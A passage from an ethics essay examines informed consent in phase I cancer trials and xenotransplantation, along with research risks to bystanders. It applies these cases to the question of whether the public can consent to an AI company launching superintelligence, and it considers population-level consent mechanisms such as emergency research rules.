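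Christopher Daugherty and his colleagues studied 144 phase I patients. *An Intervention to Improve Cancer Patients’ Understanding of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* reports that 73% had joined in search of a response against their cancer, including remission or cure, and that 61% thought the trial's main purpose was to find out whether the drug worked. The 73% figure is quoted more often, but it is weaker evidence of misunderstanding because it describes why patients joined, and Thomas would be counted in it too. The 61% were wrong about the trial's purpose if it was a classic dose-finding study.

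Most such surveys question patients only after they have talked to the trial doctors, so the results can't show what the conversation changed. *A study of motivations and expectations of patients seen in phase 1* (Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues, 2016) surveyed patients at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital, before and after their first visit to its phase I clinic. It received 396 replies to the first questionnaire and 301 to the second.

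| Patients' answers | Before the consultation | After the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| My tumour will shrink | 43% | 47% |
| My tumour will stay the same | 6% | 11% |
| My tumour will grow | 0.3% | 1% |
| I don't know what my tumour will do | 51% | 41% |
| I will have to visit the hospital weekly | 50% | 93% |
| I am willing to join a trial | 72% | 84% |

Response rates in such trials were then between 4% and 20%, so almost every patient's tumour was unlikely to shrink. The small rise in the share of patients expecting shrinkage may mean little, since about a quarter did not return the second form, but counselling did not lower that share. After the consultation, 14% expected the trial to cure them and another 37% did not know whether it would.

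Only half of the patients had expected to come every week, but almost all left knowing they would have to, so they had been listening. That practical fact had no bearing on their hopes, and their expectations of benefit did not change. A consent process that tested only practical facts would have rated these patients well informed.

The Institute of Cancer Research's *Cancer patients’ optimism exceeds what phase I trials can deliver* (2016) points out that 75% of patients in a 2003 American study expected their tumours to shrink. Udai Banerji, who led the London study, took the difference between the two studies' results as a sign that communication was improving. Differences in the countries, patients or questions could also explain it.

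### What the doctors say

Fay Hlubocky and her colleagues recorded 101 conversations in which American oncologists discussed phase I trials with patients. According to *Informed Consent Issues for Patients With Advanced Cancer in Phase I Trials* in The ASCO Post, the doctors stated the trial's purpose in 40% of the conversations. They discussed alternatives in 47%, but mentioned palliative care in about 1% and hospice in about 2%. They brought up the patient's prognosis in 29%, and hardly ever used the words "death" or "terminal".

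Among patients whose doctor had explained that the trial was meant to find a dose and identify toxic effects, 85% later gave this as its purpose, compared with 13% of the other patients. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller. If doctors explained the purpose in 40% of conversations, these rates imply that about 42% of all patients should have known it, but only 26% named safety as the purpose. This mismatch may arise because the two results come from different questions. Doctors who explain the purpose may also explain everything else better. Still, much of what looks like wishful thinking by patients may come from a lack of information.

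Other recordings show what patients hear instead. *An Intervention to Improve Cancer Patients' Understanding* describes earlier work by the same team, which found that oncologists often follow a discouraging statement about benefit with a longer encouraging one. Some told patients that the decision depended on whether they liked to "play the lottery" or wanted to "try for the home run". A patient who hears this learns that he is unlikely to benefit but might, and does not learn that researchers are running the trial to choose a dose for someone else. The written consent forms appear to be better, since other studies found that they do not exaggerate the benefit.

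Doctors may also believe that trials are meant to benefit the patients in them. In the Boston survey, only 28 of 61 doctors and other staff who had obtained consent agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to help future patients, compared with three-quarters of the patients. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes an audit of requests to admit people who did not meet the entry rules for phase I trials. By far the most common reason doctors gave was that the patient would benefit from the treatment. A widely used set of American cancer guidelines states that the best management for any patient is in a clinical trial, so a patient who believes that his trial is the best available care may be repeating his doctor's professional guidance.

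### Twelve minutes of explanation

If patients fit a trial into their idea of treatment, telling them more facts about it may not help. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, tried first explaining why researchers run trials as they do, a method they called scientific reframing.

Researchers recruited 154 patients with heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression from clinics in Massachusetts and a list of research volunteers. Each patient watched a consent presentation for a hypothetical trial in their own disease, modelled on a real one. A random half first watched a 12-minute narrated slideshow, which explained that researchers don't know which treatment is better and would have no reason to run the trial if they did. It then explained why researchers must assign treatments at random, why doctors may not freely change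 doses or add medicines, and why neither patient nor doctor may know which treatment the patient is getting. It ended by explaining that these rules exist to make the results valid, not to improve anyone's care.

The patients then filled in the ten-item questionnaire, which is scored from 10 to 50, with higher scores meaning more misconception. The slideshow group averaged 24.9 and the others 30.9. (The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the slideshow group, and Psychiatric News repeats it, but that figure doesn't fit the six-point difference in the results.) Correcting two or three of the ten answers would lower a person's score by about six points. People with less education had more misconceptions to begin with, and the slideshow seemed to help them too.

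Researchers had long worried that patients who understood trials would refuse to join them. In this experiment, 52% of the slideshow group said they would take part, compared with 56% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This offers limited reassurance because, with groups of only 74 and 80 people, the slideshow could have changed willingness to take part by anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 12. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to measure this effect.

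The patients in the study also had no real decision to make, because the researchers excluded anyone whose doctor expected to invite them into a real trial. A man with well-controlled diabetes who considers an imaginary study of inhaled insulin has little reason to resist the idea that it wasn't arranged for him, while a woman whose last chemotherapy has failed has strong reason to resist that idea about a real trial. The imaginary trials compared one treatment with another, so the slides didn't cover raising doses to find a limit. The patients answered the questions straight after the slides, which covered many of the same points, so the experiment can't show how long the correction lasts.

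*An Intervention to Improve Cancer Patients' Understanding* describes a test under harder conditions, with patients who were about to discuss a real early-phase trial with an oncologist. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Duke and the University of Chicago gave some patients a standard pamphlet and showed the others a 20-minute computer presentation, which explained that such trials are meant to help future patients and that medical benefit is unusual. Afterwards, 34% of those who saw the presentation named safety as the trial's purpose, compared with 17% of those who read the pamphlet.

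The explanation doubled the number of correct answers, but two-thirds of the people who saw it still did not answer correctly. Across both groups, 57% said that the main purpose was to see whether the drug worked, and 15% said it was to cure their cancer. Those who watched the presentation were also more likely to think that their oncologist had raised the trial because they might benefit from the drug, 47% against 26%. The researchers could not explain this. Only 130 of the 288 enrolled patients completed the interview, so the results may not hold for those who dropped out, some of whom were probably sicker.

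About three-quarters of the patients decided to join a trial, whichever explanation they had received. Nearly all who joined said they did so in large part because they wanted to feel they had done everything they could. Patients can have that reason without misunderstanding the trial's purpose, which may explain why correcting the misunderstanding changed so few decisions.

Simpler measures may help as well. In the Boston survey, patients knew somewhat more if a nurse had been present, if they had not signed at the first meeting, or if they had read the form carefully. Each was associated with a score about three or four points higher out of 100. But careful readers may have known more anyway.

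### When a high number is not a mistake

Much of the evidence that patients misestimate their chances comes from asking them to state those chances, but some may be giving something other than an estimate when they answer. The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials* describes an experiment in which Kevin Weinfurt of Duke and his colleagues tested this on 171 patients in early-phase cancer trials. They asked one group how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that the therapy would control their cancer. They asked another group how many of 100 people in the study would have their cancer controlled. The first group's average answer was 64%, and the second's was 43 out of 100.

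The two groups were in similar trials and the questions were randomly assigned, so wording accounts for the 21-point difference. A patient who says she is 90% confident may be showing her family, her doctor or herself that she hasn't given up. In separate interviews with 45 trial patients, all justified their estimates by appealing to hope and optimism. The researchers called this optimism performative, meaning that a patient who gave a high number was doing something beyond reporting a belief.

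Even the lower answer, 43 in 100, is far above the usual response rate. Part of the remaining gap may arise because patients could reasonably count a tumour that stops growing for a while as "controlled", whereas response rates exclude such tumours. But patients who knew less about research also gave higher answers to both questions, so some of the gap is probably real misunderstanding. Weinfurt had also expected people to give a lower estimate for 100 patients after talking about their confidence, but they gave a slightly higher one.

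Several bioethicists conclude that high expectations don't by themselves invalidate a phase I patient's consent. They also worry that if an ethics committee treats every hopeful answer as a misconception, a dying patient can prove that he understands only by sounding hopeless. The committee could then use his hope as a reason to keep him out of a trial he has a right to join. Joshua Pearce, who wants terminally ill patients to set their own limit on risk, would surely object, and he would be right. Banerji said after the London study that his team wanted to manage expectations "without being patronising or dismissing human hope".

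The trials have also changed. In the 1990s, patients who said a trial's purpose was to see whether the drug worked were mostly wrong. That answer is at least half right for patients in an expansion cohort, where researchers also look for tumour shrinkage.

These criticisms apply much better to misestimation than to the misconception itself. Hope can explain why a patient puts her chances at 80%, but it doesn't make her right to believe that a doctor will adjust the dose to suit her, or that somebody chose her pill because she needed it. Those beliefs are about how other people treat her, so researchers can correct them without telling her how to feel about her chances. Weinfurt suggests working with hopeful patients to make sure they are planning for all possible outcomes. A man who expects a cure but has made his will and talked to a hospice has taken the odds into account, whatever estimate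 he gives.

### What the public may think it is agreeing to

AI companies say the same project could cure disease or cause a catastrophe, and they profit if the public accepts it. An oncologist who recruits for his own trial has a similar conflict of interest, but an ethics committee has at least checked his consent form. Nobody has to approve what an AI company tells the public about its plans.

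AI users probably make some of the same mistakes as trial patients. A person who uses a chatbot every day receives a real service, just as a trial patient receives a real drug. She may conclude that the company is building its next system for people like her, and overlook that competition and revenue also shape what it builds and when. She may also wrongly assume that an independent body must approve a powerful model before release, as regulators must approve a medicine. Like Mark's mistake, both would be errors about the nature of the project, and they would undermine her agreement for the same reason.

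An equivalent of Susan's error is harder to identify in a citizen's view of AI risk. Horng and Grady could call her 30% a mistake because records of earlier trials put the figure near 5%. Experts disagree so widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe that nobody can call a citizen's estimate wrong unless it falls far outside their range. A citizen who is sure of any exact figure, though, has misunderstood the evidence. Weinfurt's remedy of asking about 100 similar people isn't available either, because there haven't been 100 similar launches to count. Pollsters who ask about extinction therefore have to ask for something close to personal confidence, and patients gave more hopeful answers to that kind of question. People asked about AI could also give more fearful answers, if they use the question to express dislike of the companies.

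The oncologists habitually followed a warning with a longer and warmer passage about benefit. An AI company that did the same could state the risk of catastrophe accurately and still leave most readers thinking mainly about cures. Its staff could believe every word, as many of the Boston doctors apparently did.

The inference from patients to the public could fail. Trial patients are ill, have met the doctor who is asking for their consent, and mostly have no other treatment left. Healthy people have less need to believe they will be rescued. Many follow AI only through the news, which may leave them too afraid or without a settled view. Most respondents in the US poll mentioned earlier already saw the danger, so ignorance of it may not be the main problem, though people can know about a danger and still be wrong about who is guarding against it.

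An experiment modelled on the one in Massachusetts could test the inference. Researchers would draw representative samples in several countries and show everyone a developer's own description of its plans for superintelligence. A random half would first see a short explanation of why the company is building the system, what nobody yet knows how to check, and who can stop a release. Everyone would then answer questions of settled fact and say separately whether the project should go ahead. The researchers would repeat the questions some weeks later. Detecting a five-percentage-point change in support would require about 1,600 people in each half, some 20 times as many as Christopher and colleagues had.

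Writing the explanation about AI would be harder than it was in medicine. A trial's written plan states its purpose, so the slides could report it. People disagree about what AI companies are really trying to do, and a biased explanation would only replace one misconception with another. Critics and supporters of the companies would probably have to write the explanation together and leave out whatever they could not agree on.

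If people who saw the explanation made fewer factual errors and supported the project just as much, then public support would not depend on misunderstanding, and companies would lose little by explaining themselves properly. If support fell sharply, any earlier approval would resemble Mark's signature, because the public would have mistaken the project for something else when they approved it.

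## Risks to people other than the patient

A slideshow might clear up Mark's misconception, and a careful doctor might bring Susan's estimate down from 30% to 5%. Both could then validly accept the trial's risks to themselves, but not its risks to other people. This limit seldom causes trouble in medicine, because a failed operation or a toxic drug rarely hurts anyone except the patient, but an animal organ can carry a virus that spreads to others. When James Hardy transplanted a chimpanzee's heart into Boyd Rush in 1964, he might have infected him with a chimpanzee virus, and if Rush had lived he could have passed it to his family and his nurses. Nobody knew then that a chimpanzee virus had already crossed into people in central Africa and was spreading as HIV.

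### Vaccination in reverse

Xenotransplantation means putting living cells, tissues or organs from an animal into a person. By the 1990s, far more patients needed organs than human donors could supply, and companies were breeding pigs with altered genes so that the human immune system would attack their organs less strongly. In 1997, laboratory experiments showed that porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) could infect human cells. A retrovirus, such as HIV, copies itself into the DNA of the cells it infects. Breeders can keep most infections out of a herd by raising it in isolation, but not PERVs, which are part of the pig's own DNA. Anti-rejection drugs also make it easier for a virus to adapt to its new host.

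That October the FDA stopped all pig transplants into people so that researchers could develop tests for PERV infection. A few months later Bach, Fishman and colleagues (1998), in *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation*, called for a moratorium on all animal transplants. The lead author, Fritz Bach, did xenotransplant research himself and advised the drug company Novartis, according to The Pharma Letter's *Moratorium In Xenotransplantation Urged* (1998).

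Bach told a US government conference that xenotransplantation was the inverse of immunisation, the journalist Lisa Seachrist reported. Vaccination protects the population but occasionally harms a recipient, whereas a xenotransplant may help the recipient but puts the population at risk. The recipient can accept the danger to himself, but he has no authority to accept it for anyone else. Bach and his colleagues concluded that the public needed some way to give or refuse its own consent, and that educating people about the risk was no substitute. They wanted a moratorium on trials and, if it ever ended, a national body to regulate the field.

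Daniel Salomon of the Scripps Research Institute told the conference that he agreed with everything in the paper "except the conclusion". He thought that Bach had overlooked a good deal of successful public work on the subject and that a public discussion didn't require a halt. The FDA took roughly the same view. It let trials resume one at a time, including transplants of pig nerve cells into people with Parkinson's disease. (Canada and Australia later held public consultations.)

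Some rough arithmetic shows why the recipient's agreement is such a poor guide here. Suppose that a pig organ gives its recipient ten more years of life, and that each transplant has a probability p of starting an epidemic like AIDS, which has killed more than 40 million people. If each victim loses 40 years, an epidemic costs 1.6 billion years of life. The transplant then gains more years than it loses, on average, only if

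p × 1,600,000,000 < 10,

which means that p must be below one in 160 million. The recipient would be sensible to accept the organ for his own sake at one in 160 million or at one in 10,000, because either risk is tiny compared with his chance of dying without it. At one in 10,000, the expected loss to other people would be 160,000 years.

Trials could never show that the risk was low enough. By the usual 95% standard, ruling out a risk of one in 160 million would take about 480 million transplants without an epidemic. In 1999 researchers reported that none of 160 people treated with living pig tissue had caught a PERV, but that result was still consistent with a risk of nearly 2% per patient. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Xenotransplantation, Consent and International Justice* (2009), accepts that the danger of an epidemic is probably very small. But he points out that nobody knows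 how small, that retroviruses can go undetected for many years, and that doing the transplants may be the only way to measure the risk.

The arithmetic doesn't prove that Bach was right to want a halt, since the true risk may have been far below one in 160 million. It also treats each operation separately. If the uncertainty is about whether pig viruses can adapt to people at all, it makes more sense to judge the whole programme. A programme that gave 100,000 patients ten more years each would add a million years of life, and the expected loss from an epidemic would equal that gain if the programme's total epidemic risk were one in 1,600. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept that risk, but someone other than the patient has to decide.

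### A recipient who may not leave

Doctors can reduce the danger to the public by watching the recipient closely, but this takes away freedoms that other research participants keep. Sparrow describes proposals from epidemiologists under which recipients would give blood and tissue samples, probably for life, and let doctors share the results. They could not donate blood, and might have to avoid travelling to places where nobody could monitor them. They might also have to tell their sexual partners about the transplant. The authorities might fine or detain recipients who stopped cooperating, and could forcibly quarantine a recipient who caught a dangerous animal virus.

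These duties conflict with a research participant's right to withdraw. A xenotransplant recipient who disappears could start an epidemic that nobody notices until it has spread, whereas a patient who drops out of a cancer trial mostly affects himself and the quality of the data.

One proposed solution is a Ulysses contract, in which a person agrees in advance to be held to a decision even if they later change their mind. In *Governance, Regulation and Public Trust in Xenotransplantation*, Fovargue (2025) doubts that such contracts would work unless someone had the money and legal authority to enforce them. Public health laws usually allow compulsion only for confirmed cases of listed diseases, but a healthy xenotransplant recipient is only at risk of infection.

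The recipient has at least given some consent, but his wife, children and nurses may not have, even though they face the earliest and greatest danger of infection. Doctors may want to monitor them too. Fovargue considers it settled that they would have to consent to monitoring, but leaves open whether they would have to consent to the risk itself. Requiring that consent could let one relative stop an operation that might save the patient's life, while not requiring it would give relatives and nurses less protection than the patient, although they gain less from the operation.

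Warning close contacts is a compromise, but it doesn't always protect them. In some HIV cure trials, participants stop taking the drugs that suppress the virus so that researchers can see whether it returns. If it does, participants can infect others while it is back. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) held a workshop on such problems in 2021. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) records that HIV researcher Donn Colby knew of two participants who had infected their regular partners, even though the research team had counselled those partners beforehand. Infections of casual partners would be much harder to detect.

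### Pig hearts and kidneys since 2022

In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into David Bennett, a 57-year-old man with terminal heart failure. He lived for two months. Tests found a pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, in the heart, although the breeder had screened the animal for it. The virus isn't known to infect human cells, so it probably posed little danger to Bennett's visitors. But if screening can miss a virus the breeder was looking for, it is even less likely to catch one that nobody knows about.

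A second man received a pig heart in Maryland in 2023, and starting in 2024, surgeons in Boston and New York transplanted pig kidneys into several living patients. One of those kidneys worked for nearly nine months. None of these recipients is known to have passed a pig virus to anyone.

Until August 2025, every such operation on a living patient in the United States was done under expanded access rather than in a trial. For expanded access, the FDA must find that the likely benefit to the patient justifies the risk to the patient. This test leaves out the people Bach was worried about, though it is sensible for an experimental cancer drug, which endangers only the person who takes it.

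The public also learned little about how the hospitals protected it. Expanded access carries no duty to publish results. Fovargue found that the hospital treating the first living kidney recipient taught the patient, his close contacts and the staff how infection monitoring would work. For the other operations, she writes, it is not known how anyone dealt with the risks to individuals or to public health. Hospitals may have taken good precautions without publishing them, but outsiders could not check. Doctors had also judged Bennett unsuitable for a human heart partly because he had not followed medical instructions in the past. Such a record matters more when other people's safety depends on the patient's lifelong cooperation.

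Formal trials have since made pig-organ transplants more orderly. In 2025 the FDA approved a trial of pig kidney transplants and another in which a pig liver outside the body filters the patient's blood. The first transplant in the kidney trial took place late that year. The trial was to start with six patients, pause while a committee reviewed the results, and perhaps expand to 50. Recipients are monitored closely for about six months and then followed for life. But FDA rules don't apply abroad, and a virus could spread across borders. Surgeons in China have transplanted pig organs into at least two living patients, and Fovargue could not establish what rules, if any, they worked under.

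The most promising protection for bystanders has come from the breeders, who used gene editing to inactivate 59 copies of PERV in the pigs used for the Boston kidneys. This deals with only one known family of viruses, but it works even if the recipient misses his blood tests, and it doesn't require asking his neighbours for anything. Bach wanted the public to consent to the risk, but most of the need for consent disappears where engineers can remove the risk.

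### What researchers owe to bystanders

Medical research often puts people outside the study at risk, and xenotransplants are an extreme case. The Tuskegee syphilis study, for example, endangered the participants' wives. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a report by an advisory committee to the US health secretary, notes that from 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the study.

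American rules still barely cover bystanders other than fetuses and newborn babies. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, they set no specific limit on the risk that researchers may impose on nonparticipants and do not require their consent. The McGill bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman was among the first to examine this gap, in *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005). He had noticed that gene therapy patients could shed the viruses used to carry new genes into their cells. He defines bystander risk as the prospect that research will directly harm identifiable people other than its participants. This excludes harm from what others later do with the findings.

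At the 2021 workshop, Kimmelman suggested that an ethics committee should ask whether a study endangers bystanders and whether another body is already managing that danger effectively. If no other body is, the committee should assess the researchers' own plan for managing the danger and have them improve it. It could require them to inform the community, or it could stop the study. It could also reclassify the bystanders as participants, in which case the researchers would need their consent.

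David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that committees should protect bystanders because everyone has a duty to avoid harming others. They limited this protection to bystanders whom the research affects directly. Resnik thinks that once people are too numerous or remote to identify, protecting them starts to become a question of public policy. For bystanders who can be identified, researchers can change the procedure, ask participants to take precautions, exclude risky participants or seek the bystanders' permission, though Resnik notes that they may refuse.

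In *Third-Party Risks in Research*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2007) thought ethics committees were the wrong bodies to handle risks to third parties. He described a committee at the University of Wisconsin that had to decide whether a man dying of liver failure could receive a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The risk to the patient hardly mattered, since he would soon die anyway, but the liver might have introduced a new disease to humanity. The committee limited itself to the patient's interests only after it was assured that others had been alerted to the wider danger.

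Hausman accepts that somebody had to consider that danger. But he argues that a hospital committee can't make public policy, and that protecting bystanders may compete with its duty to protect participants. Such a committee also reviews only research on people, while experiments on animals, plants or materials can endanger the public just as much. Finally, he argues that bystanders, unlike participants, usually haven't consented to their risk and don't stand to gain from it, so they need stricter protection of other kinds, under general policies set by representative institutions.

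By 2021 Hausman had softened his position. In an abstract published by HHS, he saw grounds for letting committees weigh risks to bystanders that resemble the risks to participants, but not the long-term effects of the knowledge gained. At the workshop he still doubted that committees would do this well, but he asked what other institution could. The following year SACHRP recommended that committees consider risks to bystanders whenever the risk exceeds that of daily life.

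People disagree more about how much risk bystanders may face without their consent. In 2017 US officials asked a group of experts about a proposed Zika challenge trial, in which researchers would deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The experts thought the volunteers could consent to their own risk. But the virus can spread through sex and severely damage a fetus, and nobody knew how long a volunteer would remain infectious. The experts said the risk to others should be close to zero and advised against the trial. A Zika trial later went ahead with its volunteers in quarantine, according to the *Nature* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Human Challenge Trials Aren’t Riskier than RCTs* (2024). Isolation is the usual way to meet the near-zero standard. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* treats isolation as an alternative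 to asking everyone nearby for consent, and notes that it considerably burdens the volunteers.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist who had served in the Zika group, came to think a limit of near-zero risk to bystanders was too strict. Regulators sometimes let researchers study people without their consent if the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. She saw no reason to protect bystanders more than those research subjects. In *Minimal or reasonable?* (Fernandez Lynch, 2020) she also considers a looser standard from negligence law, which lets people impose risks on strangers if they behave reasonably. Whether they do depends on how valuable the activity is, whether a safer way exists and whether the strangers can protect themselves.

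Frowe (2020) goes further in *Bystanders, risks, and consent*. She argues that the permissible risk should rise with a trial's expected gains, and that it is sometimes permissible to expose people to a significant risk of serious harm for the sake of others without their consent. Researchers use participants as a means of learning something, which is very hard to justify without consent, but they harm bystanders only as a side effect. An AI developer could cite this difference to argue that it is not experimenting on the public in the way the Tuskegee researchers experimented on their victims. But an act can still be impermissible if the harm it causes as a side effect is large enough.

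The launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone would fail both of the stricter standards. It would expose a healthy 20-year-old to some 70 times her usual yearly risk of death. It could pass only the reasonableness test. The enormous possible benefits favour the developer, but nobody could take precautions against extinction. Whether a safer way exists depends largely on how much the risk would fall if the developer waited.

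No ethics committee would apply any of these standards to the launch, however, because building an AI system isn't research on human subjects. Hausman gave this kind of gap as a reason to regulate dangerous research by what it may do to the public rather than by whether it enrols volunteers. American rules tell committees to consider foreseeable harms, and SACHRP suggests that a harm that has never occurred can't ordinarily be predicted. Excluding such harms would be a poor rule for new technologies. Australia's national statement on research ethics, which SACHRP quotes, instead requires committees that review animal transplants to consider how far the risks are unknown and whether the research should proceed anyway.

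### The surgery analogy, feature by feature

An animal transplant resembles the launch more closely than Bostrom's heart bypass does, because it may save a dying patient and may also harm other people. But it still differs from the launch in most respects that matter to consent.

| Feature | Heart bypass | Pig-organ transplant | Launch of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The patient, if a surgeon will operate | The patient, if a surgeon and the authorities agree | The developer, unless a government prevents it |
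| Who bears the risk | The patient | The patient, his contacts and possibly the public | Everyone alive |
| Who benefits | The patient | The patient, and later patients | Possibly everyone, in unknown shares |
| Who can leave | The patient, until surgery begins | The patient, until surgery begins; bystanders cannot | Nobody, once the system is running |
| Whose interests the operator must serve | The patient's | The patient's, within public health rules | Mainly those of the company and its owners, within the law |
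| Who could learn from the worst failure | Surgeons and later patients | The survivors of an epidemic | Nobody |

The first two rows weaken the analogy most, because only the bypass patient both makes the choice and bears the whole risk. A developer who would die in a failed launch is more like a surgeon who would die if the patient did. Such a surgeon has a strong reason to be careful, but that doesn't mean the patient has given permission.

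An operation on conjoined twins might be a better surgical comparison, since one decision applies to both bodies. In 2003 Ladan and Laleh Bijani, Iranian sisters joined at the head, chose to be separated in Singapore, although their surgeons had warned of about an even chance that at least one of them would die. They were educated adults who had thought about the operation for years, and both consented to it. Both died. If Laleh had refused, Ladan's consent would not have been enough, however much she wanted to be separated.

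Defenders of a launch could cite an English case from 2000, in which infant conjoined twins would probably both have died within months if left joined, because the stronger girl's heart was keeping them both alive. Separation was certain to kill the weaker girl. The parents refused, but the Court of Appeal allowed the operation, and the stronger girl survived. A legitimate authority therefore approved a fatal operation over a family's objection, partly because both twins would probably have died without it. Bostrom makes much the same argument about humanity, but the twins had months to live and most people have decades. The surgeons also left the decision to a court, where each twin had her own lawyer.

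A surgeon must put his patient's interests before his own and his hospital's. When a second person's life is involved, medicine tries to give that person a separate representative. For example, transplant surgeons take no part in deciding whether a donor has died, so the donor's own doctors answer only to the donor. People who never buy an AI company's products have no such representative when the company decides to launch one. An independent regulator could partly serve as one.

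Xenotransplantation comes closer to the launch in the last row of the table. A new epidemic could kill millions before anyone traced it to a transplant, and the virus would keep spreading even if the operations stopped. But humanity has survived epidemics and learned from them, and the survivors could ban animal transplants. For that reason alone, a society might accept a higher chance of a pandemic than of extinction.

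### Bystanders who also gain

The best reply to Bach's argument is that it doesn't fit AI. Xenotransplantation puts the population at risk to benefit one patient, whereas a successful AI launch could cure diseases throughout the population. The launch is therefore like neither vaccination nor its reverse, because both the risk and the benefit may fall on everybody.

One of the main objections to animal transplants is that the recipient's neighbours bear a risk for someone else's benefit. The neighbour of an AI laboratory may have less reason to object on these grounds because she could benefit from its work too, particularly if she is ill.

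Even in ordinary surgery, an expected benefit doesn't replace the patient's consent. Governments sometimes impose medical risks on people to protect them and others, and compulsory vaccination is the clearest example. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that fined people $5 for refusing smallpox vaccination. The vaccine killed one or two in every million people who received it for the first time. A 5% risk of death is at least 25,000 times higher. The vaccine had also been in use for a century, a legislature had approved the policy, and people could refuse by paying the fine.

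How much each person stands to benefit also matters. Sparrow argues that animal transplants are unjust between countries because a new virus would reach everyone, while the organs would go mostly to people in rich countries. In a 2004 book, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, whose company now runs the American pig-kidney trial, proposed answering this kind of objection by combining animal transplants with a package of global health measures. She suggested that people in poor countries would agree to the package as a whole. Sparrow doubts that their agreement would carry much weight if they gave it because they had no other way to get basic health care.

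The same doubt would apply to a promise that AI will bring medicine to the poor. A mother with no clinic nearby might reasonably accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for treatment for her child. Existing drugs and a nurse could treat many such children without that risk, so she would be accepting it partly because others had failed to provide them. A developer could answer this objection by making a binding commitment before launch to share the benefits. That would improve the bargain, though people would still have to accept it.

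### Whether a ban also kills

The other reply is that if the public forbids the launch, it also decides for people without their consent, just as the developer would by launching. Some of the people who will die this year would gladly take a 5% risk of immediate death for a good chance of living for centuries. On this view, both sides are gambling with other people's lives, though the deaths under a ban would come more slowly.

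At the 2021 workshop, the philosopher Jonathan Herington pointed out that cancelling a study to protect bystanders may only move the risk to someone else, such as the patients who would have benefited from the results. The FDA's halt in 1997 presumably also moved some risk to patients, but not much, because pig organs were then so likely to fail.

A ban on superintelligence does more than let people die, because it holds back people who are trying to help. This weakens the reply, often made by supporters of a ban, that letting someone die is less serious than killing him. Suppose a man is drowning and a swimmer sets out to save him. If I stay on the beach, I fail to help. If I hold the swimmer back until the man goes under, I have done something much worse, and many people would say I am almost as guilty as if I had pushed him in. A ban seems closer to the second case.

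The case changes if the only way to reach the drowning man is to drive a speedboat through a crowd of bathers, with a 5% chance of killing all of them. If I take the keys, I still prevent a rescue and the man will die, but I don't wrong him as I did before. He had a claim that nobody should stop the swimmer because she endangered only herself, but that claim doesn't extend to a rescue that puts the bathers at such risk. The philosopher Philippa Foot described a similar case, in which a driver hurrying to save five people can reach them only by running over a man trapped on the road. She thought the driver must stop. If she was right, a person who blocks the road doesn't murder the five.

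Preventing a rescue is therefore sometimes as bad as imposing a risk and sometimes the right thing to do, depending on whether the rescuer was entitled to impose the risk. If the boat had only a one in a billion chance of hurting anybody, taking the keys would be outrageous. The deaths under a ban are a poor argument that a launch is permissible, because the ban wrongs the people who die only if the launch was already permissible, and that has to be shown in some other way.

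A defender can extend the analogy by saying that the bathers are drowning too, only more slowly. This is fair, and it makes the risk easier to accept for bathers who want to be rescued. But some of them can stand for another 40 years and would rather wait for a safer boat, and the driver can't pick up the willing ones without endangering the others. If he could, the objection to his trip would largely disappear, and anyone who stopped him would bear a heavy responsibility.

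Suppose, though, that deaths under a ban count exactly as much as deaths from a failed launch. The comparison still doesn't always favour launching. With a 5% risk and a population of eight billion, launching today means 400 million expected deaths. Waiting a year costs 62 million lives, even if we assume that a successful launch would have saved every one of them. If the year's work lowers the risk by d, the wait reduces expected deaths when

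62 million + (0.05 − d) × 7,938 million < 400 million,

which gives d > 0.0074. A year's delay would thus save lives on average if it cut the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point, from 5% to below 4.3%. If safety research were making no progress, the same count would favour launching at once. This leaves out future generations, who would favour waiting, and the length of the lives that a launch might bring, which Bostrom's models take into account.

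The argument that refusal kills has more force against a badly designed ban. If a law banned both superintelligence and narrow AI systems that design cancer drugs, patients who died for want of those drugs would have a real complaint, because the drugs would have endangered only people who agreed to take them. A ban that lasted for decades after researchers had made the technology safe would wrong people in the same way. The FDA halted pig transplants so that researchers could develop particular tests, then let trials restart one by one. Supporters of an AI ban owe the dying at least as much: a stated reason for the delay, serious work on removing that reason, and every other treatment available in the meantime.

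## Ways a population can give or refuse consent

Anyone who launches superintelligence, or bans it, decides for billions of people whom nobody can ask individually. Researchers and governments have faced smaller versions of this problem when testing treatments on unconscious accident victims, deciding whether a country should allow animal organ transplants, and looking for places to bury nuclear waste. Each time they consulted a group instead of each person, but the groups had very different powers to refuse.

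### Emergency research

A person bleeding to death after a car crash can't read a consent form, and there may be no time to find a relative. But if researchers never ran trials on such patients, doctors would keep using emergency treatments that nobody has properly tested. Since 1996 a US rule has let researchers enrol these patients without consent. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, covers only people whose lives are in danger and for whom the available treatments are "unproven or unsatisfactory". The trial must offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit, and it must be impractical to run without the exception.

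Before a trial starts, researchers must publicise it and its risks, and consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. If they can't reach a patient's legal representative in time, they must try to find a relative and ask whether he or she objects. A relative can therefore keep one patient out, but the community can't stop the trial. The FDA states in its guidance that consultation is not community consent. An ethics committee decides after hearing the community's views. The committee may let people opt out in advance, for example by wearing a bracelet, but the rule doesn't require this.

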